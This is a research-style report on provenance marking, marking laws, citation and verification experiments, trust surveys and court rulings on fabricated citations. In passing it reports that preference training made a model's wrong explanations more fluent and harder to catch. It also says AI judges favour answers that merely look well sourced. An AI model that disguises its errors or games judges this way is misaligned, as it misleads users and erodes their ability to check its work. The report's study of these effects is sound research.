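Researchers could measure durability by uploading signed files to each platform, downloading them again and counting the surviving manifests. Heavy losses are likely, because platforms routinely compress images and, as Nemecek and colleagues point out, recompression invalidates the hash even when the picture looks the same. But there is no reliable figure for these losses.

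A related test measured labels instead. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, checked whether platforms labelled AI-generated images and videos. As IPTC recounts, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything in the test that came from OpenAI's models. The results for other companies' output were patchier:

- LinkedIn labelled everything from Google but nothing from Meta AI.
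- Pinterest labelled Meta AI's content but missed Google's.
- Instagram recognized some of the images from Meta AI, its own parent company's system, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognize them.

Much of this seems to come from incompatible formats. OpenAI and Google declare AI origin in a C2PA manifest, but they use different versions of the specification. Meta puts the same information in ordinary, unsigned photo metadata, in a field that IPTC designed. IPTC recommends that AI companies use both methods. IPTC has an interest in seeing its field used more widely, but the test supports the recommendation, since a platform that reads only one kind of record will miss the other.

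The test can't show how often platforms remove manifests, because an AI image also appears unlabelled when a platform fails to read the manifest or reads it without showing a label.

### Count AI-made files and camera files separately

A single figure such as 0.22% combines AI images, whose manifests disclose that a machine made them, with photographs, whose manifests are evidence that a camera captured them. OpenAI signed six of the 15 images that Metawatch found, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker signed any of them. Some of the Adobe images could be edited photographs with a camera's manifest underneath, but Metawatch does not yet analyze the individual assertions.

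The distinction matters most when a file has no manifest. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 pictures, of which 500 come from AI systems and 500 from cameras. The share of the unsigned pictures that are AI-made depends on which kind usually has a manifest:

| AI pictures with a manifest | Camera pictures with a manifest | All pictures with a manifest | AI-made share of the unsigned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
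| 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 48% |

In the first two rows, half of all pictures have a manifest, but a missing manifest supports opposite conclusions. In the third row, which is closer to the present situation, the newsroom can infer almost nothing from a missing manifest, because 48% of the pictures without one are AI-made, compared with 50% of all pictures. A person who dismissed every picture without a manifest as fake would wrongly reject 495 of the 500 camera pictures.

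The table assumes that nobody removes manifests on purpose. People who want to pass off AI images as photographs will remove them, so a missing manifest is even weaker evidence that a picture is genuine.

The true rates for the two kinds of file are unknown. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labelling. These are shares of products, and a few popular generators could produce most of the images. In May, Canon began offering news organizations a C2PA system for two of its camera models, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026). Some Leica and Sony cameras also support the format. But most photographers keep a camera for years, so new models change the share of signed photographs slowly.

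### Laws that require marking

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, is in force. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the duty began on 2 August 2026 for systems that reached the market from that date. Older systems had until 2 December.

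That second deadline has just passed, so the duty now applies to both old and new systems. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cobalt, notes that content already in circulation before 2 August is exempt, although the European Commission recommends marking it where feasible. Unmarked AI images from earlier years will therefore remain online.

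The European Commission has published a voluntary code of practice with practical steps for meeting these duties (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The rules also cover text, for which marks are least robust. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic described in August how it would mark Claude's text.

Article 50 applies to AI systems, not cameras. If companies comply, the newsroom will be closer to the situation in the first row of the table, where most AI pictures have a mark and most photographs don't. A missing mark would then be some evidence that a picture didn't come from a law-abiding company's system, but it would still be weak evidence that the picture is genuine, because a forger can remove the mark or use a model that doesn't add one.

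California's AI Transparency Act covers online platforms and device makers as well as AI providers. Assembly Bill 853, an amendment of October 2025, set the starting dates. Large AI providers had to begin marking images, video and audio on 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance data they find in files and may not knowingly remove it. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must give users of new products the option of including such data in the files they record.

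## Experiments on citations, checking and users' trust

Users may ignore both the marks that laws can require on AI-generated files and the citations that companies can add to chatbot answers. According to the trust hypothesis, people will grow wary as more claims become uncheckable. There is an economic reason to expect this, but research on how people judge information gives several reasons for doubt. Experiments since 2024 have tested parts of both arguments.

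### Why trust might fall, and why it might not

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens when buyers can't judge quality, using bad used cars, or "lemons", as his example. Suppose half the used cars in a town are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers offer about $7,000, the average value. Owners of good cars won't sell for that, so mostly bad cars stay on the market, and buyers who realize this lower their offers.

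In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described the harder case of goods with "credence qualities", which buyers can't easily judge even after the purchase. Diners won't go back to a bad restaurant because they can judge it once they've eaten there, but a driver may never learn whether an expensive repair was necessary, so a dishonest mechanic can keep his customers.

Unresolved claims are like the repair. A user can test a chatbot's recipe by cooking it, but may never find out whether a stationmaster had really been a ship's carpenter. If users know that some of these claims are false but can't tell which, they should discount them all, as Akerlof's buyers do. The company also gains little from making such claims more accurate, because users can't see the improvement.

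This argument assumes that users notice which claims they can't check. They may instead go by surface cues, such as links or a friendly tone. They may also check less as they trust more. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trust is the opposite of monitoring. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't watch the repair. If the same is true of chatbots, people who trust one may never notice how many of its claims they can't check.

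Experiments can tell these possibilities apart only if they separate three things:

- Apparent checkability is whether an answer looks as if someone could check it, for example because it has links.
- Actual checkability is whether a reader can reach a record that settles the claim.
- Discovered error is what happens when a reader learns that the answer was wrong.

### Adding citations, good and bad

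In March 2024, Ding and colleagues had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own choice, which GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences. They randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations per answer. Some people's citations led to relevant web pages, while others' came from previous participants' questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

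The average trust rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations added 0.39 points to trust and random ones added about 0.13.

The paper concludes that even random citations raise trust, but the 0.13-point difference between random citations and none is too small to support this. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.4, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.11 for that difference. The analysis also treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so even the effect of relevant citations is less certain than it looks.

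Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, report a much larger, preregistered experiment, meaning that they published their plan of analysis beforehand. They showed 4,927 people, a sample representative of US adults, answers to nine search questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. The text came from Google's AI Overviews and was the same for everyone, but six randomly assigned groups saw it presented differently. Participants rated its accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on 7-point scales, which the researchers averaged into a trust score. The table compares five groups with the sixth, which saw a plain AI answer:

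| Presentation | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| With reference links | +0.091 |
| As ordinary search results, not AI | +0.043 |
| With the share of users who found it helpful | +0.018 (not significant) |
| With an explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 (not significant) |
| With colors marking how certain the AI was | −0.157 |

The links raised people's trust in the answer by less than a tenth of a point. Marking uncertainty lowered trust by more than that, even though it gave readers more information about which passages to check.

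Li and Aral also replaced one link in some answers with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by only 0.021 points, which was not significant. They conclude that links raise trust even when the links are invalid or hallucinated. But they changed only one link per answer, and participants had to click it to discover the problem, so it is safer to conclude only that one bad link did little to reduce trust under these conditions.

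This test left out two of the nine questions because Google's original answers already contained errors. The AI Overview on how governments fight inflation listed raising spending and cutting taxes among the methods, and cited an article about fighting *deflation*.

### Preferences of ordinary users and researchers

Votes on competing answers are another kind of evidence. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from the public between March and May 2025. Users asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and chose the better one. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar site to gather votes on questions about scientific literature. Most of its 20,832 votes came from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications.

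Both teams used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score based on its features. If the first answer's score is higher than the second's by d, the probability that a voter prefers the first is:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

With d = 0 the probability is 50%, and with d = 0.29 it is 57%. The table shows how much each feature contributed to d:

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
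| Supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Length of the answer | +0.334 | +0.141 |

Search Arena's users favored answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as those with supporting ones. Many of the irrelevant citations led to pages that were loosely related to the answer or said something slightly different, so a hasty reader could easily have mistaken them for support. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on users' preferences.

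This is only a correlation. An answer that makes more points usually has more citations of both kinds, so users may simply have preferred fuller answers. Miroyan and colleagues also judged citation support in only about 800 conversations, because fetching and reading the cited pages was expensive.

The researchers who voted on SciArena preferred answers whose citations supported the claims and marked down those whose citations did not. Their expertise may explain this, since a biologist may know what a cited paper found without opening it. The sites also differed in other ways. On SciArena, both systems worked from the same 30 extracts from papers and wrote in plain text, so there were fewer differences in style to influence the voters.

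*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) analyzed 12,249 SciArena votes by these researchers, controlling for each answer's length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. One that spread its citations over a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. SciArena's own analysis had found a slight preference for more citations, so the direction of this small effect depends on what the analysis controls for. In a second, much smaller dataset, experts also penalized answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list.

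Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four AI judges, which could not open the sources. The judges' preference for varied citations was 5.2 to 7.5 points, about three to four times as strong as the researchers'. Companies often use AI judges like these in training, so a chatbot could learn to make its answers look well sourced without making them easier to confirm.

### How often people open sources

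People seem to check chatbot answers less often than they say they do. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% said they verified answers at least some of the time. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants checked citations in only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Even this figure is too high, because the experiment counted holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address as checking, and few of the addresses would have been enough to confirm an answer.

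Of the participants who saw one citation per answer, 25% checked at least once during the experiment, compared with 58% of those who saw five. Extra citations may therefore encourage checking even though they add little to trust.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension in January and February 2026. The extension tracked their Google searches for up to two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, it also removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another group used Google as usual, and a third was redirected to Google's conversational AI Mode.

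For every 100 searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it clicked on 38 ordinary search results, compared with 61 for people whose extension hid it. People who saw the Overview were also a third more likely to click on nothing. For searches that did not trigger one, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference. People without Overviews were just as satisfied with their searches.

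These figures cover clicks on ordinary results, not on the sources cited in the Overview, and people often click for reasons other than checking. Still, any visit to another website gives users a chance to notice an error in the Overview. The audit of AI Overviews described earlier found 11% of their claims unsupported, so many unsupported claims probably go unnoticed.

Clicks are also an ambiguous sign of doubt. In Li and Aral's experiment, participants with more trust in the AI answers clicked on more links but spent less time on each task. On Baier's account, they should have clicked less if clicking were mainly a form of monitoring. They may have clicked more because they were more interested in the subject.

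### What checking does to trust

In Ding and colleagues' data, people who checked an answer's citations tended to trust that answer less. Distrust leading people to check is a better explanation than checking causing distrust, because participants' trust ratings did not fall on the questions after a check, even when the citation they had looked at was random.

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested the effect of checking more directly, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. They told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was more conversational with some participants than with others. There were also four versions of the verification tool:

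- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that participants had to click to check the information before continuing
- a button that they could click if they wanted to
- no tool at all

Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The warning icon did not reduce their trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the information. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it, a far higher rate of checking than in Ding and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a button is more noticeable than a numbered citation.

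People who chose to check may have been more suspicious to begin with, but that can't explain the effect of a button that everyone had to click. A more important limit is that the assistant was always wrong, so a tool that made people distrust everything would have looked just as successful.

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also included correct answers. Each of the 560 participants rated nine chatbot answers, of which three were accurate, three had minor errors and three had major ones. In the answers about what happens if you swallow gum, the minor error was an added claim that gum often blocks the intestines, and the major error was that gum tickles the internal organs. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results, and a third had to run a search for each answer.

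Both groups with search results rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the first group did. Those who searched for themselves also rated the correct answers as more accurate and felt more confident in their judgments. Checking therefore helped people tell good answers from bad ones, which links alone had not done for Search Arena's users. Both groups also thought less of the chatbot overall, which was reasonable because it got two-thirds of its answers wrong. People might react differently to a chatbot that was usually right.

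### Learning that an answer was wrong

Warren and colleagues found that confidence scores and source labels stopped affecting trust once people learned whether an answer was correct. In their June 2025 experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the possible answers were wrong, and the wrong dose was five times the right one. The screenshot showed a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, a combination of sources and cautious or confident wording, or nothing extra. The icons made the answer look checkable, but participants could not open any sources from the screenshot.

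Before learning which answers were correct, participants rated the correct ones 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. Source icons produced 0.16 standard deviations more trust than percentages. After the researchers revealed which answers were correct, participants trusted those answers 1.9 standard deviations more than the wrong ones.

Discovering an error lowered people's trust by about 12 times the largest difference in trust between indicators. The drop was larger when they had seen a high-confidence indicator than when they had seen a low-confidence one.

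The same experiment suggests how checking might affect trust over time. Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on a 5-point scale when the answer turned out to be right, and fell by 1.42 points when it turned out to be wrong. If e is the share of answers that turn out to be wrong, the average change is:

change in trust = 0.45 × (1 − e) − 1.42 × e

This is zero when e is about 0.24, so by this estimate, finding out the truth would raise average trust if fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. The threshold is rough because each participant judged only one answer from an unfamiliar chatbot, and the effects of many answers may not simply add up.

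If the pattern holds, a larger share of unresolved claims would mean that users of an accurate chatbot see fewer of the confirmations that could have raised their trust, and users of an inaccurate one see fewer of the errors that would have lowered it. The trust hypothesis would then be more plausible for accurate systems than for inaccurate ones, which is the opposite of what people would want from a warning signal.

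None of these experiments tested the hypothesis, which concerns people who look for a record and find nothing. Li and Aral's experiment with broken links came closest, but it did not establish how many people tried the links. When participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked random citations, they gave the answers an average rating of 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. A direct test would have people search for evidence on a mixture of claims, including some that no accessible record covers, and measure their trust after each search.

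### Error verifiability

Chatbots often explain their answers, and a good explanation should expose a mistake. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability: how well an explanation helps a reader to tell right answers from wrong ones. To measure it, they first have raters judge answers without explanations, which divides the answers into four groups. They then measure how often raters judge each group correctly with the explanations. These percentages are invented:

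| Answers | Raters' verdict without the explanation | Judged correctly with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 40% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 70% |
| Right | Rejected | 80% |
| Right | Accepted | 98% |

The score is the plain average of the four percentages, here 72%. Each group counts equally so that a chatbot's high accuracy doesn't mask its errors. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts everything will be correct 90% of the time but score only 50% (the average of 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%).

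Zhu and colleagues used AI models as the raters for most of their tests, which covered seven chatbots and five sets of mathematical and factual questions. The most accurate chatbots tended to have some of the lowest scores, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Training on preferences between answers seemed to contribute to this. On school-level math problems, the raters caught 72% of the wrong answers they had previously accepted from a small model called Tulu. After Tulu was trained this way, they caught 60%. The researchers suggest that this training makes wrong explanations more fluent and so removes clues to the error.

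They also tested 19 students on 40 competition math problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, which could be due to chance, but the explanations gave these students no large benefit.

Rewriting explanations in a simpler or more structured style did not reliably help, nor did adding expressions of doubt where the model was less confident. The method that worked for factual questions was having a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim in the explanation and mark the errors, which raised the scores by 3 to 9 percentage points. A chatbot's explanation of a factual answer mostly consists of further claims, which readers also need outside information to check.

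If more accurate systems make errors that are harder to see, users will discover fewer errors, because there are fewer to find and people miss a larger share of those that remain. Their trust could then rise faster than accuracy. This would work against the trust hypothesis, although the chatbots in these tests are no longer the latest.

### Provenance labels on images and video

Labels showing where a picture came from can have similarly mixed effects. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed social media posts to 595 people in the US and UK, along with information about the origin and editing of the posts' images and videos. This information often made people doubt deceptive media, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images into one.

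But when the provenance information was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest media. They confused the credibility of the provenance record with that of the media itself. An accurate news photograph could lose readers' trust for the same reason if its certificate expired or if its manifest broke when a website compressed the file.

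## Whether public trust follows the share of uncheckable claims

The experiments above followed people for two weeks at most, but the trust hypothesis is about populations over years. If it is right, surveys should find that trust in AI falls after the unresolved share rises. Surveys found a sharp fall in trust among software developers in 2025, but they did not measure the unresolved share, and there are several other explanations for the fall.

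### What a test would need

Researchers would have to survey the users of several AI products repeatedly. At the time of each survey, they would also measure the unresolved share of the answers those users get. A simple regression could then show whether that share predicts trust in the next survey:

next trust = a + b × unresolved share + c × current trust + d × error rate + f × exposure + g × news coverage + h × general attitude + residual

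Trust here is the percentage of a product's users who say they trust its answers. The regression estimates the coefficients from the data, and the residual is the part of trust that the other terms don't predict. The constant a sets the overall level of trust. If the hypothesis is right, b is negative. If b were −0.3, a rise in the unresolved share from 20% to 30% would predict trust 3 points lower in the next survey, other things being equal.

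The remaining terms deal with rival explanations:

- **Current trust.** People who distrust a product this year will probably distrust it next year, whatever happens to its answers.
- **Error rate.** A product that makes more unresolved claims may also make more false ones. Researchers would have to measure errors using questions with known answers, because nobody knows how many unresolved claims are false.
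- **Exposure.** Heavy users tend to be more trusting. In a survey of 934 people, *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) found that those with more trust in generative AI also used it more often. A survey at a single date can't show which causes the other.
- **News coverage.** Stories about lawyers who cited invented cases could lower trust among people who have never had a bad answer themselves.
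- **General attitude.** Worries about privacy or the pace of change can affect any question about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), more US adults expect AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one.

Researchers should measure the share of unresolved claims the same way each time, using questions that users actually ask. A fixed list of test questions would miss the change if users began asking about more obscure subjects.

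Trust could also affect the unresolved share. People who distrust a chatbot may ask it only questions whose answers they can check, which would lower the share. Researchers should also test whether trust predicts the later unresolved share.

One national survey repeated for a few years gives far too little data to estimate seven coefficients. Surveying ten products every three months for two years would give 70 pairs of consecutive surveys, which might be enough.

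No published study appears to have tested whether public trust follows the share of uncheckable claims. Data on trust are much easier to find than data on the share of claims left unresolved, which nobody seems to have tracked over time for the answers that a product's users receive. The repeated news audits count faulty answers, and the reference audits count fabrications in published papers.

### Developers' trust in the accuracy of AI

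The best-known figures come from the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) asked how much people trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their work, on a five-point scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust" with a neutral midpoint.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took the survey | about 65,000 | about 49,000 | about 31,000 |
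| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% | different question |
| Use AI tools now | 62% | 79% | different question |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% | different question |
| Distrust it | 30% | 46% | different question |
| Have a favorable view of AI tools | 72% | 60% | 62% |

Developers' trust in AI tools fell by 10 or 11 percentage points from 2024 to 2025, depending on which figures are used. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports a fall from 43% to 33%, while Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a fall from 40% to 29%. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives both 33% and 29% for 2025. The lower figures probably leave out people who "highly trust" AI. In 2024, 2.7% chose that answer and 40.3% chose "somewhat trust". In 2025, about 3% chose "highly trust", which leaves roughly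 30% for "somewhat trust".

Trust among people learning to code fell from 49% to 37%. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) says that a new neutral option in 2025 partly redistributed their answers. That can't be right for the trust question, because the 2024 version already had a neutral option, which 23% of learners chose.

The 2026 survey replaced the question. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked 14,304 people how far they trusted the output of AI tools or agents at work:

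| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison doesn't work because someone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks could easily have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025. If only the two answers about "many tasks" counted as trust, the 2026 figure would be 23%, and trust would seem to have fallen again. The 31% also matches neither of the published figures for 2025. The question about favorable views changed less, and its results suggest opinion was fairly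 stable between 2025 and 2026.

Of these survey results, the 48% figure bears most directly on the trust hypothesis. Many developers say their trust depends on being able to check the output, and 93% say it is at least somewhat important for AI answers to name their sources. But people who say this may not lose trust when checking becomes harder, and a single survey can't show whether they do.

Survey wording also has a large effect on reported trust. In 2024, DORA, a Google research program on software development, found that only 24% of its respondents trusted AI-generated code "a lot" or "a great deal". That figure excludes people who chose "somewhat", the next answer down in DORA's *Survey Questions*. In Stack Overflow's survey the same year, nearly all of the 43% who expressed trust chose "somewhat trust".

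These respondents are not a random sample of developers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits people mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Developers who now take their questions to a chatbot visit the site less, so they are less likely to see the survey. Those who remain may be more skeptical of AI than developers in general.

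### The public's trust in AI answers

The most useful data on the general public come from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, which covers about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. In June and July 2025, 54% said they had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week. Of these, 50% trusted such answers. A third said they always or often clicked the links, 37% sometimes did, and 28% rarely or never did.

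Among people who trusted AI answers, 46% said they often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The report suggests that users follow links to learn more, not to check the answer. It also allows for the opposite explanation, that people may come to trust the answers because the linked pages agree with them. Some respondents wrote that they checked answers about health or politics elsewhere, and one trusted AI for facts that other sources could confirm. That person's reasoning fits the hypothesis that trust depends on how many claims can be checked, but the report doesn't say how many others think the same way.

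The institute's *Digital News Report 2026* measured something narrower, trust in news from chatbots. About a fifth of people trusted it, compared with 37% for news in general, according to Press Gazette, a British trade publication. In the UK the figure for chatbots was only 6%. But Amy Ross Arguedas, one of the report's authors, says in Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that trust is quite high among people who use chatbots for news. Because trust can differ so much between the general public and users, a test of the hypothesis needs trust figures from the people who see the claims.

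Ross Arguedas also describes a clear correlation across countries, with more people using chatbots where more people trust them for news. Trust may lead to use, use may lead to trust, or both may depend on general enthusiasm for new technology. Nobody has compared these figures with the share of claims that people in each country can check, although Wikipedia's uneven coverage suggests that this share varies.

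The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 4% of all respondents always or often click from chatbots to the original news source. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, gives the figure as 42% of chatbot users. These figures are consistent, since about 10% of respondents used a chatbot for news each week, and 42% of 10% is about 4%. Users' reasons for clicking included verifying facts (44%) and checking the source (43%), so at least some of them use links to check claims. All of these figures depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

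*AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 38% of people across nine countries in 2026 had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. The 2025 figure covered only six countries, so the change in countries may account for part of the rise.

Exposure to AI is hard to measure. Pew Research Center has asked US adults five times how often they think they interact with AI. The share answering at least several times a day was 28% in December 2022, 22% in February 2024 and 36% in February 2026. The early drop came while chatbots were spreading rapidly, so the question evidently measures what people think of as AI as well as how often they encounter it. People also see AI answers without asking for them. In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026), 77% of US adults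 said they came across such summaries at least sometimes.

Few surveys ask the public specifically about accuracy. In April 2026, Pew Research Center found that people who used chatbots for health information were more likely to call the information convenient than accurate. Convenience could keep people using a chatbot even if they doubted its answers.

### Why trust can fall while use rises

The developers' trust may have fallen because they learned more about the tools' mistakes. In the 2025 survey, 66% said they were spending more time fixing AI-generated code that was "almost right". Trust could then fall as more of them used the tools regularly, even if the tools stayed the same. But experience doesn't always lower trust. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, first in a lecture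 and then in a longer project, and found that their trust rose on average.

Another possible explanation is that different people answered. In 2024 the number of answers to the trust question was close to the number of current AI users, so Stack Overflow probably asked only them. Suppose it did the same in 2025, and trust stayed at 43% among the 62% of developers who already used AI. If the 17% who had started since then were half as trusting, overall trust would have fallen to about 38%, half the actual drop. Even if none of the new users trusted AI, it would have fallen only to 34%, so they can't easily explain the whole drop. The previous year's results also count against this explanation, because use rose from 44% to 62% while trust stayed about the same.

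A change in the mix of respondents' countries could also have contributed. According to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 22% in Germany. A small shift between the two countries would make little difference, but if developers in India fell from 15% of the sample to 5% and developers in Germany replaced them, overall trust would fall by 3.4 points.

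Developers may also have given AI harder work. Someone who asked for short functions in 2024 and whole features in 2025 could see more failures from a better tool. This explanation supports the trust hypothesis most, because the results of harder tasks are often harder to check. But the survey did not follow the same developers or record how difficult their tasks were.

Trust and reliance can move in different directions. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) measures trust with a questionnaire and reliance by how often people accept AI answers as correct. Surveys of how often people use AI measure neither, since a developer can ask for code every day and reject half of it. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 61.3% of developers said their reliance on AI coding tools had increased since they first adopted them, and 14.5% said it had decreased.

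Using a tool without trusting it can be sensible if checking its output is quick. Suppose a function takes an hour to write by hand, and getting and testing an AI draft takes 10 minutes. If 40% of drafts fail and the developer then writes the function by hand, the average time is 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 34 minutes, a saving of 26 minutes per function. Without a test, the developer would have to use every draft unchecked or give up on the tool.

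Developers are a poor group for testing whether trust follows the share of uncheckable claims, because they can run code and see whether it works. Much of their distrust therefore probably comes from errors they have found, not from claims they couldn't check. Some properties of code, such as whether it has a security flaw, are hard to test, but readers usually can't test an answer about local history at all.

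People who don't learn whether a system's answers were correct may keep trusting a bad system. In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance to the quality of an advisor's help only when they learned the correct answers. If the same holds outside the laboratory, trust should fall faster among developers, who discover errors, than among people who ask chatbots about subjects they can't check. The trust hypothesis predicts the reverse. An annual survey would help to decide between these predictions if it asked both groups the same question about accuracy, how often they had found an error, and how often they had looked for a record and failed to find it.

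## How courts, publishers and mathematicians respond to claims they cannot check

An institution's rules show what it is prepared to act on, beyond what people say about AI in surveys. Courts, journals and mathematicians have to decide which material to accept, what proof to demand and whom to hold responsible for errors. They can refuse material made with AI, accept it only after a check, or treat it like any other material. If uncheckable claims reduce institutions' trust, refusals should be most common where checking is hardest.

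### The duty to check a court filing

In 2026, courts have mostly accepted AI-assisted filings as long as whoever signs them has checked them. The Nebraska Supreme Court set out the reasoning in *Prososki v. Regan*, decided in March. A lawyer in a divorce case had filed an appeal brief full of false citations. He denied using AI and blamed a cracked laptop screen, a mix-up of drafts and careless copying from a legal database. The judges did not believe that this explained the errors, but they decided that it made no difference whether AI had written the brief, because professional rules already required the lawyer to verify it.

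One of those rules forbids lawyers to "knowingly" make a false statement of law. The judges held that failing to check a brief properly can count as knowing, so a lawyer can't defend himself by saying he trusted his software. They struck out the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline. In fairness to his client, they still looked for plain errors in the lower court's decision and found none. The court suspended the lawyer in April, according to the website Legal AI Governance.

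The opinion lists 20 authorities that the brief had cited wrongly:

| Main problem | Authorities |
|---|---|
| The case did not exist | 4 |
| The citation was incorrect | 6 |
| The case, statute or court rule was real, but the brief misquoted or misrepresented it | 10 |

A program that only looked up each citation would have passed the last ten.

The same court took the same approach in *State v. Smith* on 4 December, as Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports. A brief in a criminal appeal cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain where the cases came from, but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that section. The judges removed the citations and the arguments attached to them without establishing where the citations came from, and they referred the lawyer for discipline. They let the rest of the brief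 stand, unlike the brief in the divorce case.

Whether AI invented those two cases is therefore unresolved. A public tracker of AI incidents still included *State v. Smith* among 48 entries and listed generative AI as the system involved, although the tracker's rules exclude judgments that leave the origin open. Counts of such rulings are a poor measure of how much judges distrust AI, because some rulings make no finding about AI.

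### An invented precedent with no effect on the outcome

A fabricated citation can have little effect on a case's result, as one English case shows. A Crown prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at age 11. Her written record of the decision cited three times a 2024 case called *R v J*, which does not exist. She later said she had meant a 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had relied on were not in that decision either.

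*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but rejected the challenge. For them, the real question was whether the principles were wrong in law. The boy's barrister accepted that several of the principles were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others. A claim with a fabricated citation can still have support in other records, and the judges consulted those records themselves.

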